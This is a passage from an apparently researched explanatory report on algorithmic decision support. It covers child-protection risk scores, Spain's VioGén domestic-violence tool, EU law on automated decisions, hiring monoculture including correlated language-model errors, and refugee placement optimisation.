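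Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the county had also commissioned an independent evaluation from Stanford University. According to Cheng and colleagues, the evaluation found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. The tool made decisions to investigate more accurate, but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate.

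### The Colorado trial

The child-protection system itself decides when to open a case or place a child in foster care, so counts of these decisions are a weak test of whether children are safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) instead used hospital records and compared randomly assigned families. The figures here come from the latest version (February 2026).

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They investigate about 30% of the reports. The Auckland group had built the county a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the new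 allegation, so the same family would get the same score whether the call was about a fractured skull or a missed lunch.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software randomly assigned 4,681 children to one of two groups the first time their household appeared. The team could look up scores during its discussion for only one of the groups. Children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, and the researchers tracked mothers so that siblings would stay in the same group even if their households changed. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

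Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. This result is only suggestive, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers had named the six kinds in advance, but not how they would combine them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower. This result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not planned to test it.

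Other findings make a real effect more plausible. All six kinds of visit became less common. The system was down when the team tried to look up scores for 11% of the children assigned to have them, and these children did no better than the control group. Families didn't seem to be avoiding hospitals, since total visits did not fall significantly. However, the numbers of new reports and removals didn't change detectably, though the trial was too small to rule out sizeable effects on removals.

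Because both groups shared the same investigators, the gains might have come at the control group's expense. Grimon and Mills checked whether control children did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were imprecise.

### Better decisions without following the score

Teams did not investigate more children overall or shift investigations towards children with high scores. With or without the tool, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score. This makes sense because state law requires an investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. The county had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

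The teams got better at choosing among children with similar scores. Among the children they decided not to investigate, a later index of harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had a score, which suggests that the teams passed over fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% without it. The investigators didn't see the scores, so the difference probably came from which children the teams sent them to visit.

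The score may have helped by saving staff from piecing together the family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. It may also have reminded them to consider that history. This would fit the teams' notes, in which staff more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time when they had a score. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. A plain one-page summary might have worked as well, but the trial didn't test one.

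Staff in Douglas, another Colorado county, also seldom changed their minds because of a risk score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports, some of which had scores. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but largely ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to old history or lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

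A second randomised trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, had a different pattern. It covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors used scores to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Scores can therefore help both when staff act on them directly and when they mainly prompt a better discussion.

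### Disparities and the estimate for full automation

In the Colorado control group, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more harm-related hospital visits than other children. With the tool, these gaps and the gap for Black children shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

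The trial included only 170 Black children, so its results on how often they were investigated are also uncertain. Without the tool, staff investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. Some of these comparisons rest on little more than 20 children, so the size of the change is unreliable.

The county couldn't legally let the score decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what full automation would have done. They took the control group, ranked the children by score and imagined investigating the top 30%, the same share that staff investigated. This rule and the staff's real decisions can combine in four ways:

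| Staff decision | Score-only decision | How the child would have done under the score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | As observed |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Assumed to be no worse than observed |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit |

The third row favors the algorithm because it is calculated as if cancelling an investigation never hurts a child. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Even with these advantages, the score alone did slightly worse than staff with the score, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. Such a benefit would be implausibly large, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who didn't.

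The difference between staff using the algorithm and full automation was not statistically significant, so the study's conclusion that people and the algorithm together "outperformed" either alone is better supported for the comparison with staff alone. If staff had followed the score alone, they would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than they did without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

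A milder form of automation would require an investigation of every child who scores above a cutoff. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff did not have the tool, but only about 0.1 above when they did. Since staff with the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, a mandatory rule would mainly have added investigations of those who were not.

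### VioGén in Spain

Spanish police use a score to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, such as whether the man used a weapon or was controlling, and software called VioGén produces a risk level that determines the woman's protection. As in Allegheny County, staff can override the result in only one direction. An officer can raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a conference poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues.

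Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reports in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that in practice officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Its audit text in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raised the level even less often when they felt overworked.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband had beaten her while their four children were at home. She told officers that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and he later killed her.

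Between 2007 and the time the AI Incident Database recorded her case, men killed 247 women after a VioGén assessment. ABC News later put the total at 274. In a review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk.

These deaths are a reason to examine the system, but the figure of 55 out of 98 doesn't show that its scores are useless. Suppose 90,000 women have a low score and 10,000 have a high one. If one in 3,000 of the first group and one in 500 of the second are killed, 30 women with low scores and 20 with high scores will die. Most of the deaths follow a low score, although a high score means six times the risk. Also, if police prevent a killing because of a high score, low scores will account for a larger share of the remaining deaths.

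The 95% is also ambiguous by itself, since officers may usually agree with the score because it is usually right. A better test would be whether officers raise the level more often when the score is too low, as the software fault made it possible to check for screeners in Allegheny County. Without that evidence, there is little reason to assume that Spanish officers catch errors as well as the American screeners did. The screeners had the caller's story, separate records and their own recommendation before they saw the score. A Spanish officer enters the answers and then gets a result based on them, so a wrong answer can distort both the officer's judgment and the score.

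The original score also covered very different events. According to Martinez and colleagues, it estimated the risk of any new violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. A man who sends forbidden messages every week may be more likely to reoffend than one who is likely to kill. In 2019 the system therefore gained a separate scale that raises an alert when there is a risk of very serious or lethal violence.

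Eticas had offered the Interior Ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén several times since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing about it. That left the group to do a weaker audit from outside, starting in 2021, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score. The group acknowledges that its sample does not represent victims in general, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

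VioGén's defenders say that it has saved lives and that the police can't prevent every killing through one assessment. Professor Juan José López-Ossorio told ABC News that the technology and all the institutions involved must keep improving because "risk varies over time". This is a fair point about a form completed on the night of a complaint, and it makes human contact more important, since officers who stay in touch with a woman can learn that her former partner has found her new address.

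A new version, VioGén-2, came into use in January 2025. It abolished the lowest category, for cases in which police had detected no appreciable risk, so every woman who reports violence now starts at low risk or higher. Officers no longer get a rating that in effect means there is nothing to do. The change doesn't provide more officers, though, and if the same number have to protect more women, each woman may get less attention.

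BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman in Benalmádena who went to the police that same month after her former partner threatened her. She died on 9 February. Because her score was already medium, a better prediction alone might not have saved her, and what the police do after a medium score also matters.

### When a human role is real in European law

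Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

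A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it merely supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

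The judgment's test is how much influence the score has in practice. It sets no percentage of cases above which human involvement no longer counts. Automated decisions remain lawful if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, with suitable safeguards.

Officers' 95% rate of agreement with VioGén's scores resembles the pattern in the SCHUFA case, but the GDPR does not cover police work to prevent crime. A separate directive on police data has a similar restriction on fully automated decisions, and a court would have to decide whether the reasoning in SCHUFA applies to it. The court should also ask why officers agree with the score. Even at 95% agreement, officers have a real role if they assess each woman carefully and reach the same result as the system, but not if they approve whatever appears on the screen.

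Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias and also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their results, and stop them. VioGén's ban on lowering a risk level is hard to reconcile with the power to reverse a result, although the ban protects women from officers who don't believe them.

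The Act's high-risk uses include systems that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén seems to be one, but Martinez and colleagues describe it as a conventional statistical tool that is not based on artificial intelligence. If it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, Article 14 won't apply to it, however much officers rely on the score.

The requirements for these uses are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

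## Hiring markets in which many employers use the same model

Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally apply to another. But if both employers rank applicants with the same model, applying again helps little, because the model will make the same mistake. This is a realistic danger because a few vendors supply screening software to many employers. In May 2023, HireVue's customers included more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses the same system and criteria, so each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. In practice, vendors can adapt their models to each client and recruiters can consider other information, so employers' decisions usually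 overlap only partly.

An employer can't detect this problem by testing its own model. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in résumé screening at a single employer. Applicants whom only the algorithm picked were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than those whom human screeners also picked. On this evidence, the employer and each of its competitors should adopt the algorithm, but the experiment can't show what happens when they all do.

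### A better ranking and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that hires can get worse when employers use the same algorithm. In their main model, two employers have one job each. They hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates always accept. Each employer can use its own recruiter, who ranks candidates independently of the other employer's recruiter, or a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to every employer that uses it.

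Suppose two employers are choosing among three candidates. The best is worth 10 to either employer, and the others are worth 4 each. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 70% of the time and last 30%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 85% of the time and last 15%. The table shows how likely each employer is to hire the best candidate.

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
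| Both use recruiters | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Employer 1 uses the algorithm, Employer 2 a recruiter | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

With two recruiters, the best candidate goes without a job only if both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). With a shared algorithm, a single mistake is enough to leave that candidate without a job. The expected total value of the two hires is 13.46 with the recruiters and 13.10 with the algorithm, even though the algorithm is better than either recruiter alone.

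The employers will still choose the algorithm. If both start with recruiters, Employer 1 gains by switching. Employer 2 then falls to 40.25% and gains by switching too. Both end up at 42.5%, which is worse than where they started, but neither can do better by going back to a recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. Second, an employer that hires after its competitor does better if the competitor used a less accurate ranking.

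These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking but not in all of them. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, an employer can even do better by using its competitor's algorithm than by using an equally accurate recruiter. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases the total is about 4% lower, and in another, with three employers, each employer's expected value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. A good enough algorithm removes the loss. In the example above, it would have to be right more than 91% of the time.

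In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when every employer chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would achieve. The result covers any number of employers, recruiters and algorithms. (Jon Kleinberg, not Robert, co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

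The proof assumes that no hire has a negative value. It also assumes that, wherever the other candidates are placed, a ranking is at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings can violate this second assumption without restriction, the loss has no limit, but milder violations weaken the guarantee only gradually. A model with a strong bias against some group could violate the assumption by usually ranking that group's best members below weaker outsiders. The guarantee is therefore least reliable for strongly biased models, where monoculture is most worrying. It also covers only the total value to employers, so it does not protect an applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects.

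### The same number of jobs

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, candidates accept any offer. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, let applicants have preferences too. In their model, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and all employers agree on what makes a good applicant but see only a noisy score. Applicants' preferences among employers vary at random, but all applicants would take any job over none. The outcome is a stable matching, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to what they have. Deferred acceptance, which Chile uses to assign school places, produces stable matchings.

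The employers in this model are so alike that they all end up with the same cutoff. Each makes an offer to everyone who scores above it, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The simplest case has two employers with jobs for half of the applicants. Suppose all applicants are equally good, so differences in scores are pure luck.

If the two employers share a score, half of the applicants must pass the cutoff. Those applicants get both offers and take the one they prefer. If the scores are independent, each applicant has two chances to pass, so the cutoff must be higher. Only 29.3% can pass at each employer, which means that 50% (70.7% × 70.7%) fail at both.

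| | Shared score | Independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Job with preferred employer | 50% | 29.3% |
| Job with the other employer | 0% | 20.7% |
| No job | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a job for one person who applies to only one employer | 50% | 29.3% |

The same number of people are left without a job, but with a shared score everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Peng and Garg prove that the average applicant is also better off in this sense in the general model. A shared score also reduces the advantage of people who send many applications. In the table, a second application raises the chance of a job from 29.3% to 50% if scores are independent, but doesn't change it if employers share a score. This matters when applying is expensive. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended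 a private high school.

Employers lose nothing in this example, because all the applicants are equally good. When applicants differ, employers do much better with independent scores, because whether someone gets a job then depends on their highest score. With enough employers, a strong applicant's highest score will almost certainly exceed a weaker applicant's, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Together the employers hire almost exactly the best people, although none of them could have identified those people alone. With a shared score, a single error can keep a strong applicant from getting any job.

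The average therefore leaves out a trade-off for strong applicants. If employers score applicants independently, strong applicants are almost sure to get a job, though perhaps not the one they want most. A shared score gives them a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job. Which system they should prefer depends on how much they fear being out of work.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the most common objection to monoculture, that it excludes more people, by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed. If two employers share a ranking and the first hires the top person, the second hires the runner-up, so someone rejected by one employer isn't necessarily rejected by all. They also doubt that a shared algorithm is generally more likely to shut out a whole social group. A shared algorithm will do this if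 it ranks everyone in the group last, but independent algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, even if none of them ranks the group last.

Hedden and Raghavan criticise the work of the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who is concerned with an earlier stage, in which software decides whose application a person will read. Creel argues that people whom the software screens out everywhere never had a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the software is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They are right that a count of rejections greatly overstates how many jobs people lose. But a good applicant who loses a job to a weaker one because of a shared mistake is still harmed, even if the total number of jobs is fixed, and Peng and Garg's model predicts more such cases.

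The number of people hired may not be fixed either. In a stable matching, employers that miss out on one applicant move on to others until they have filled their jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) instead assumes a single round in which all employers choose their interviewees at the same time. Each employer can interview a limited number of people and wants to hire as many as possible. The shared score is the applicant's chance of passing an interview, and applicants with several offers pick one at random.

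Suppose two employers can each interview one person. One applicant has a 90% chance of passing and another has 60%. In the version of the model where an applicant passes everywhere or nowhere, two employers that both interview the first applicant can expect 0.45 hires each. If one interviews the second applicant instead, it can expect 0.6, and the expected total rises from 0.9 to 1.5. Following the ranking therefore hurts the employer as well as the applicants. Baek and colleagues find that as interview slots become very scarce, the gain from such strategic choices approaches a factor equal to the number of employers, and the result is almost as good as a central planner could achieve.

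But to choose well, an employer has to know whom its competitors are interviewing. Even in a simple case with two pools of applicants, it would need hundreds of observations to work out from its own records which pool to pursue. Only the shared platform has the data to detect when employers are crowding into the same pool, so Baek and colleagues want platforms to disclose it. Chile's school platform likewise had data that families lacked, and it warned them that too many others had applied to the same schools.

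### Fair rankings with unequal results

A shared score can also harm one group even when every employer treats all groups equally. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) examines what happens if employers' or colleges' scores agree more closely for some groups than for others. This could happen if employers use the same vendor's score for people with little work history but their own interviews and references for everyone else.

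Suppose the applicants in the two-employer market above fall into two groups of equal size. The employers share a score for each applicant in one group and score the other group independently. All applicants are still equally good, and there are still jobs for half of them. To fill the jobs, each employer now needs a cutoff that 38.2% of each group passes.

| | Group with a shared score | Group with independent scores |
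|---|---|---|
| Pass at Employer 1 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Pass at Employer 2 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Get a job | 38.2% | 61.8% |

An auditor who checked either employer alone would find no difference between the groups. Yet people in the second group are 1.6 times as likely to get a job as people in the first, because those rejected by one employer are no less likely to be accepted by the other. An auditor would have to follow applicants across both employers to find this disparity.

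Castera and colleagues prove that a group's risk of getting no place rises as its own scores become more correlated and falls as other groups' scores become more correlated. The proof covers two colleges, and more colleges if they are sufficiently alike. They don't estimate how large the effect is in real hiring, and few datasets would make such an estimate possible.

### Different language models with the same mistakes

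In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used more than 350 language models to test whether employers that buy models from different companies get independent opinions. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

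If two models are both wrong about a question with three wrong answers, they will pick the same one a third of the time by chance. On the smaller leaderboard, models that were both wrong picked the same answer 60% of the time. On the larger one, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than by chance. But models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more than others, which suggests that their shared origins also matter. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

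Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. In one simulation, every employer had the same job to fill and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, which a random ranking ignores, so not all of the difference is harm.

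The researchers also simulated stable matchings between 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each. Applicants got jobs they liked best when all employers used the same model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Applying to more employers also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely if employers ranked people at random.

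To measure how well employers hired, the researchers rated some of the pairings by hand and simulated a smaller market with 30 applicants and 15 employers. Among the markets that used language models, employers hired worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They hired best when they used the newest model from each of five companies, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. The newest models' accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, much as a sufficiently accurate algorithm's does in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

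Employers therefore have little reason to pick a weaker model just to be different. But the random selection included less accurate models, so this comparison doesn't show that similar errors are harmless. Equally accurate models with less similar errors might have done better. The newest models in the study, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, were from 2024. If the trend has continued, the models employers can buy now make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

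### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues have the best evidence from real hiring. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The researchers treat applicants the model doesn't recommend as rejected, because recruiters with thousands of applications are unlikely to look further. An applicant's results count for any other pymetrics application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance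 can affect a whole job search.

Different employers used exactly the same model in 42 cases, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Applicants were more often assessed by several different models that used the same game results. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. On average, a position's model rejected 41.8% of applicants, so four independent decisions would reject about 3% of people from all four positions (0.418⁴). The researchers' more careful calculation, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also gives a significantly lower share of people rejected by all the positions they applied to than the researchers observed, for every number of applications.

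The headline figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all of them, is less informative because only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so it represents about 20 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position through pymetrics, so this data cannot show them being rejected repeatedly.

The higher rejection rates don't prove that the shared vendor caused them. Even independent employers will tend to reject the same people if some applicants are less suitable than others, and the researchers had no separate measure of suitability. They compare their results with an earlier study of about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, in which repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. But that study's designers made the résumés equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age. Differences in quality could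 hardly have produced repeated rejections there, so the comparison can't show how many of the rejections in the pymetrics data were mistakes. One of the researchers, Sarah Bana, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the pymetrics study contains no causal evidence.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, which no study of ordinary recruiters could do. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. Whether someone was rejected everywhere therefore depended on where they applied as well as on how the models judged them. When the simulation limited people to positions that similar applicants had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

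The data also show that a test can miss harm in individual positions when it pools them all. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, pymetrics passed this test for every racial group, as its own researchers had reported earlier. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, pymetrics failed the test for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only people who gave their race, about 40% of the total.

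### Restoring a second opinion

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would provide. They propose combining the algorithms into one ensemble that every employer would use. In the first example, a vendor could combine one recruiter's ranking with the algorithm's and give both employers a list that starts with the top candidate from each ranking. One of the employers would hire the best candidate whenever either ranking put that candidate first, which happens 95.5% of the time. That equals the best result in the table, even though both employers use the same list.

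An ensemble can always do at least as well as the separate algorithms in it, because it has all their information. But Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether an ensemble is practical. Competing employers would have to give their recruiters' judgments to a common vendor, and each would be tempted to save money on recruiters and rely on everyone else's. The ensemble also needs members that make different mistakes. Combining several leading language models may add little for this reason, so human judgments could be worth including even if they are less accurate than the models.

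A vendor could instead try to train several models that don't all fail on the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) find in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that one set of training data can be enough for this if the mistakes come from random choices made during training. With a suitable training method, retraining on the same data with new random choices makes it much less likely that every model will be wrong about the same applicant.

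Even employers that train separate models could all overlook the same people if they use the same small dataset. Suppose one in 1,000 suitable applicants has an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 past records has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, and every model trained on that sample may reject such applicants. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing them falls below 1%.

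Random selection can also give applicants whom the model rejects a chance of being considered by a recruiter. Creel favours individual employers randomising some of their decisions, and Bana recommends regularly letting a random group of applicants past the software to see how they do. If ten employers each let through, at random, 5% of the people their shared model rejects, someone whom the model always rejects has a 40% chance that at least one recruiter will read their application. For an average pymetrics position, which gets about 2,400 applications, recruiters would have around 50 more to read. Employers would also learn how often the model rejects good applicants, which they can't learn from the ones it accepts.

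## Placing refugees by predicted employment

Refugees whom a government brings in from abroad usually have little say in where they will live, although the first town can affect their work and income for years. In the United States, those with relatives in the country normally go to live near them. A resettlement agency decides where to send the rest, who make up about a third of cases (a case is usually a family).

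*Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes how agencies placed refugees by hand. Each week, staff from nine agencies met and took turns picking cases from those cleared to travel. Placement officers at each agency then went through their cases one at a time, looking for a community with a free place, housing, English classes and support in the family's language. Officers at HIAS, founded as the Hebrew Immigrant Aid Society, had to keep track of about 20 communities. In 2017, HIAS's placements left families' support needs unmet 38 times, and 26 of these involved language.

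The officers chose before the refugees arrived and without interviewing them. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues explain in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (*Science*, 2018) that officers mainly considered which local offices had room, and did not systematically check how similar refugees had fared there. To share the burden fairly, Switzerland distributed asylum seekers at random among its 26 cantons, in proportion to population, without looking for good matches.

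### Predicting jobs and scoring families

Bansak and colleagues' system, GeoMatch, works in three steps. It first trains a separate model for each town, using data on refugees who went there. From facts such as age, education, language and country of origin, the model predicts a new arrival's chance of finding work in that town. Separate models can show that a town suits some refugees better than others, which a general list of good towns would miss. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French improves African refugees' chances of finding work more in French-speaking cantons than in others.

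The second step combines the predictions for a family's adults, because families stay together. GeoMatch calculates the chance that at least one adult finds work:

family score = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Here a₁ and a₂ are the first and second adults' chances in the same town. Annie MOORE, the software that HIAS began using in May 2018, adds the chances up instead, which gives the expected number of jobs. The two scores can favour different towns, as in this invented example:

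| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| First adult's chance of a job | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second adult's chance of a job | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one job (GeoMatch) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Expected number of jobs (Annie) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

GeoMatch's score suits an agency that mainly wants to avoid leaving families without a wage, and Annie's suits one that wants as many people in work as possible. GeoMatch's formula also assumes that the chances of each adult in a family finding work are independent. If two adults hope for work at the same factory, the chance that at least one finds a job is lower than the formula gives.

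In the third step, an optimiser assigns all the families together. In tests, GeoMatch gave each town the same number of cases as it had actually received. Annie can also limit how many places families take up in English classes, schools and housing, and rule out communities that lack support for a family's language or nationality, for large families or for single parents.

HIAS had little data for training Annie's model. The developers used records of 2,486 refugees, and only seven of the 20 communities had received at least 200. The developers treated the other 13 as a single place, so the model could not predict which of them offered a particular refugee the best chance of work.

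The first version of Annie also planned only one week at a time. It could give a town's last place to someone who would gain slightly from it, a week before someone arrived who would gain a lot. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced Annie 2.0, which considers whether to save a place for a later arrival. In tests, the new approach reached over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of the year's arrivals, compared with under 90% for methods like the old one.

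### What HIAS staff could see and change

Annie's developers designed it "in deference to HIAS decision makers", according to *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021). Its screen showed each family and community as a tile. An officer could drag a family to another community and see the family's new score and the new total number of expected jobs. If the community lacked support that the family needed, the tile turned red.

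An officer could also lock one family's placement and have the software rearrange the other families around it. On such a screen, the official in the two-person example at the start would have seen the total fall after moving P to place 1.

Officers needed this freedom because the model left out much of what they and the local offices knew. The software could keep linked cases, such as adult siblings, in the same community, but it did not process the free-text notes that often described medical needs. An officer who read that someone used a wheelchair had to find accessible housing without its help. Local offices might also know about a new employer, an empty flat or a group of volunteers. Ahani and colleagues report that automating the routine work let staff spend more time on difficult cases, such as people with severe medical conditions.

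But the total on the screen counted only jobs. If an officer moved a kidney patient closer to a hospital, the software might show a loss of 0.2 jobs but not the medical benefit. An officer who had to defend such moves to a manager might make fewer of them. Ahani and colleagues do not report how often staff changed the software's suggestions or how the families they moved fared. A log of the changes, combined with the employment reports that agencies already had to file, could have shown whether the changes reduced employment as much as the software predicted.

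### Gains from replayed data

Both teams tested their software on refugees who had already arrived. The software reassigned these people on paper, and the teams used the model's predictions to estimate how many would have found work.

| | Actual placements | Optimised placements | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch, US: employed after 90 days | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland: employed in third year | 15% | 26% | 73% |
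| Annie, HIAS in 2017: expected jobs after 90 days | 158 | 193–218 | 22–38% |

The range of gains for Annie reflects different rules. The highest figure comes from letting communities take 10% more refugees than they actually received and ignoring the support that families needed. Requiring that support lowered the gain by only about three percentage points. Without a rule on family size, the software sent many single people to the three communities with the best job prospects and larger families elsewhere. Requiring an average of at least 2.5 people per case in every community reduced the gain to between 22% and 28%. Raising that minimum average to three reduced it to between 7% and 12%, because the software left nearly a quarter of the families without a placement.

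A more basic problem, as with the forecast for St. Louis homeless services, is that the same model was used to choose the placements and to evaluate them. Suppose one refugee has a 50% chance of work in Town 1 and 40% in Town 2, and another has 30% and 20%. Each town has one place, so either assignment gives 0.7 expected jobs. If the model wrongly puts the second refugee's chance in Town 1 at 40%, the optimiser will place that person there and predict 0.8 jobs, although the true figure is still 0.7.

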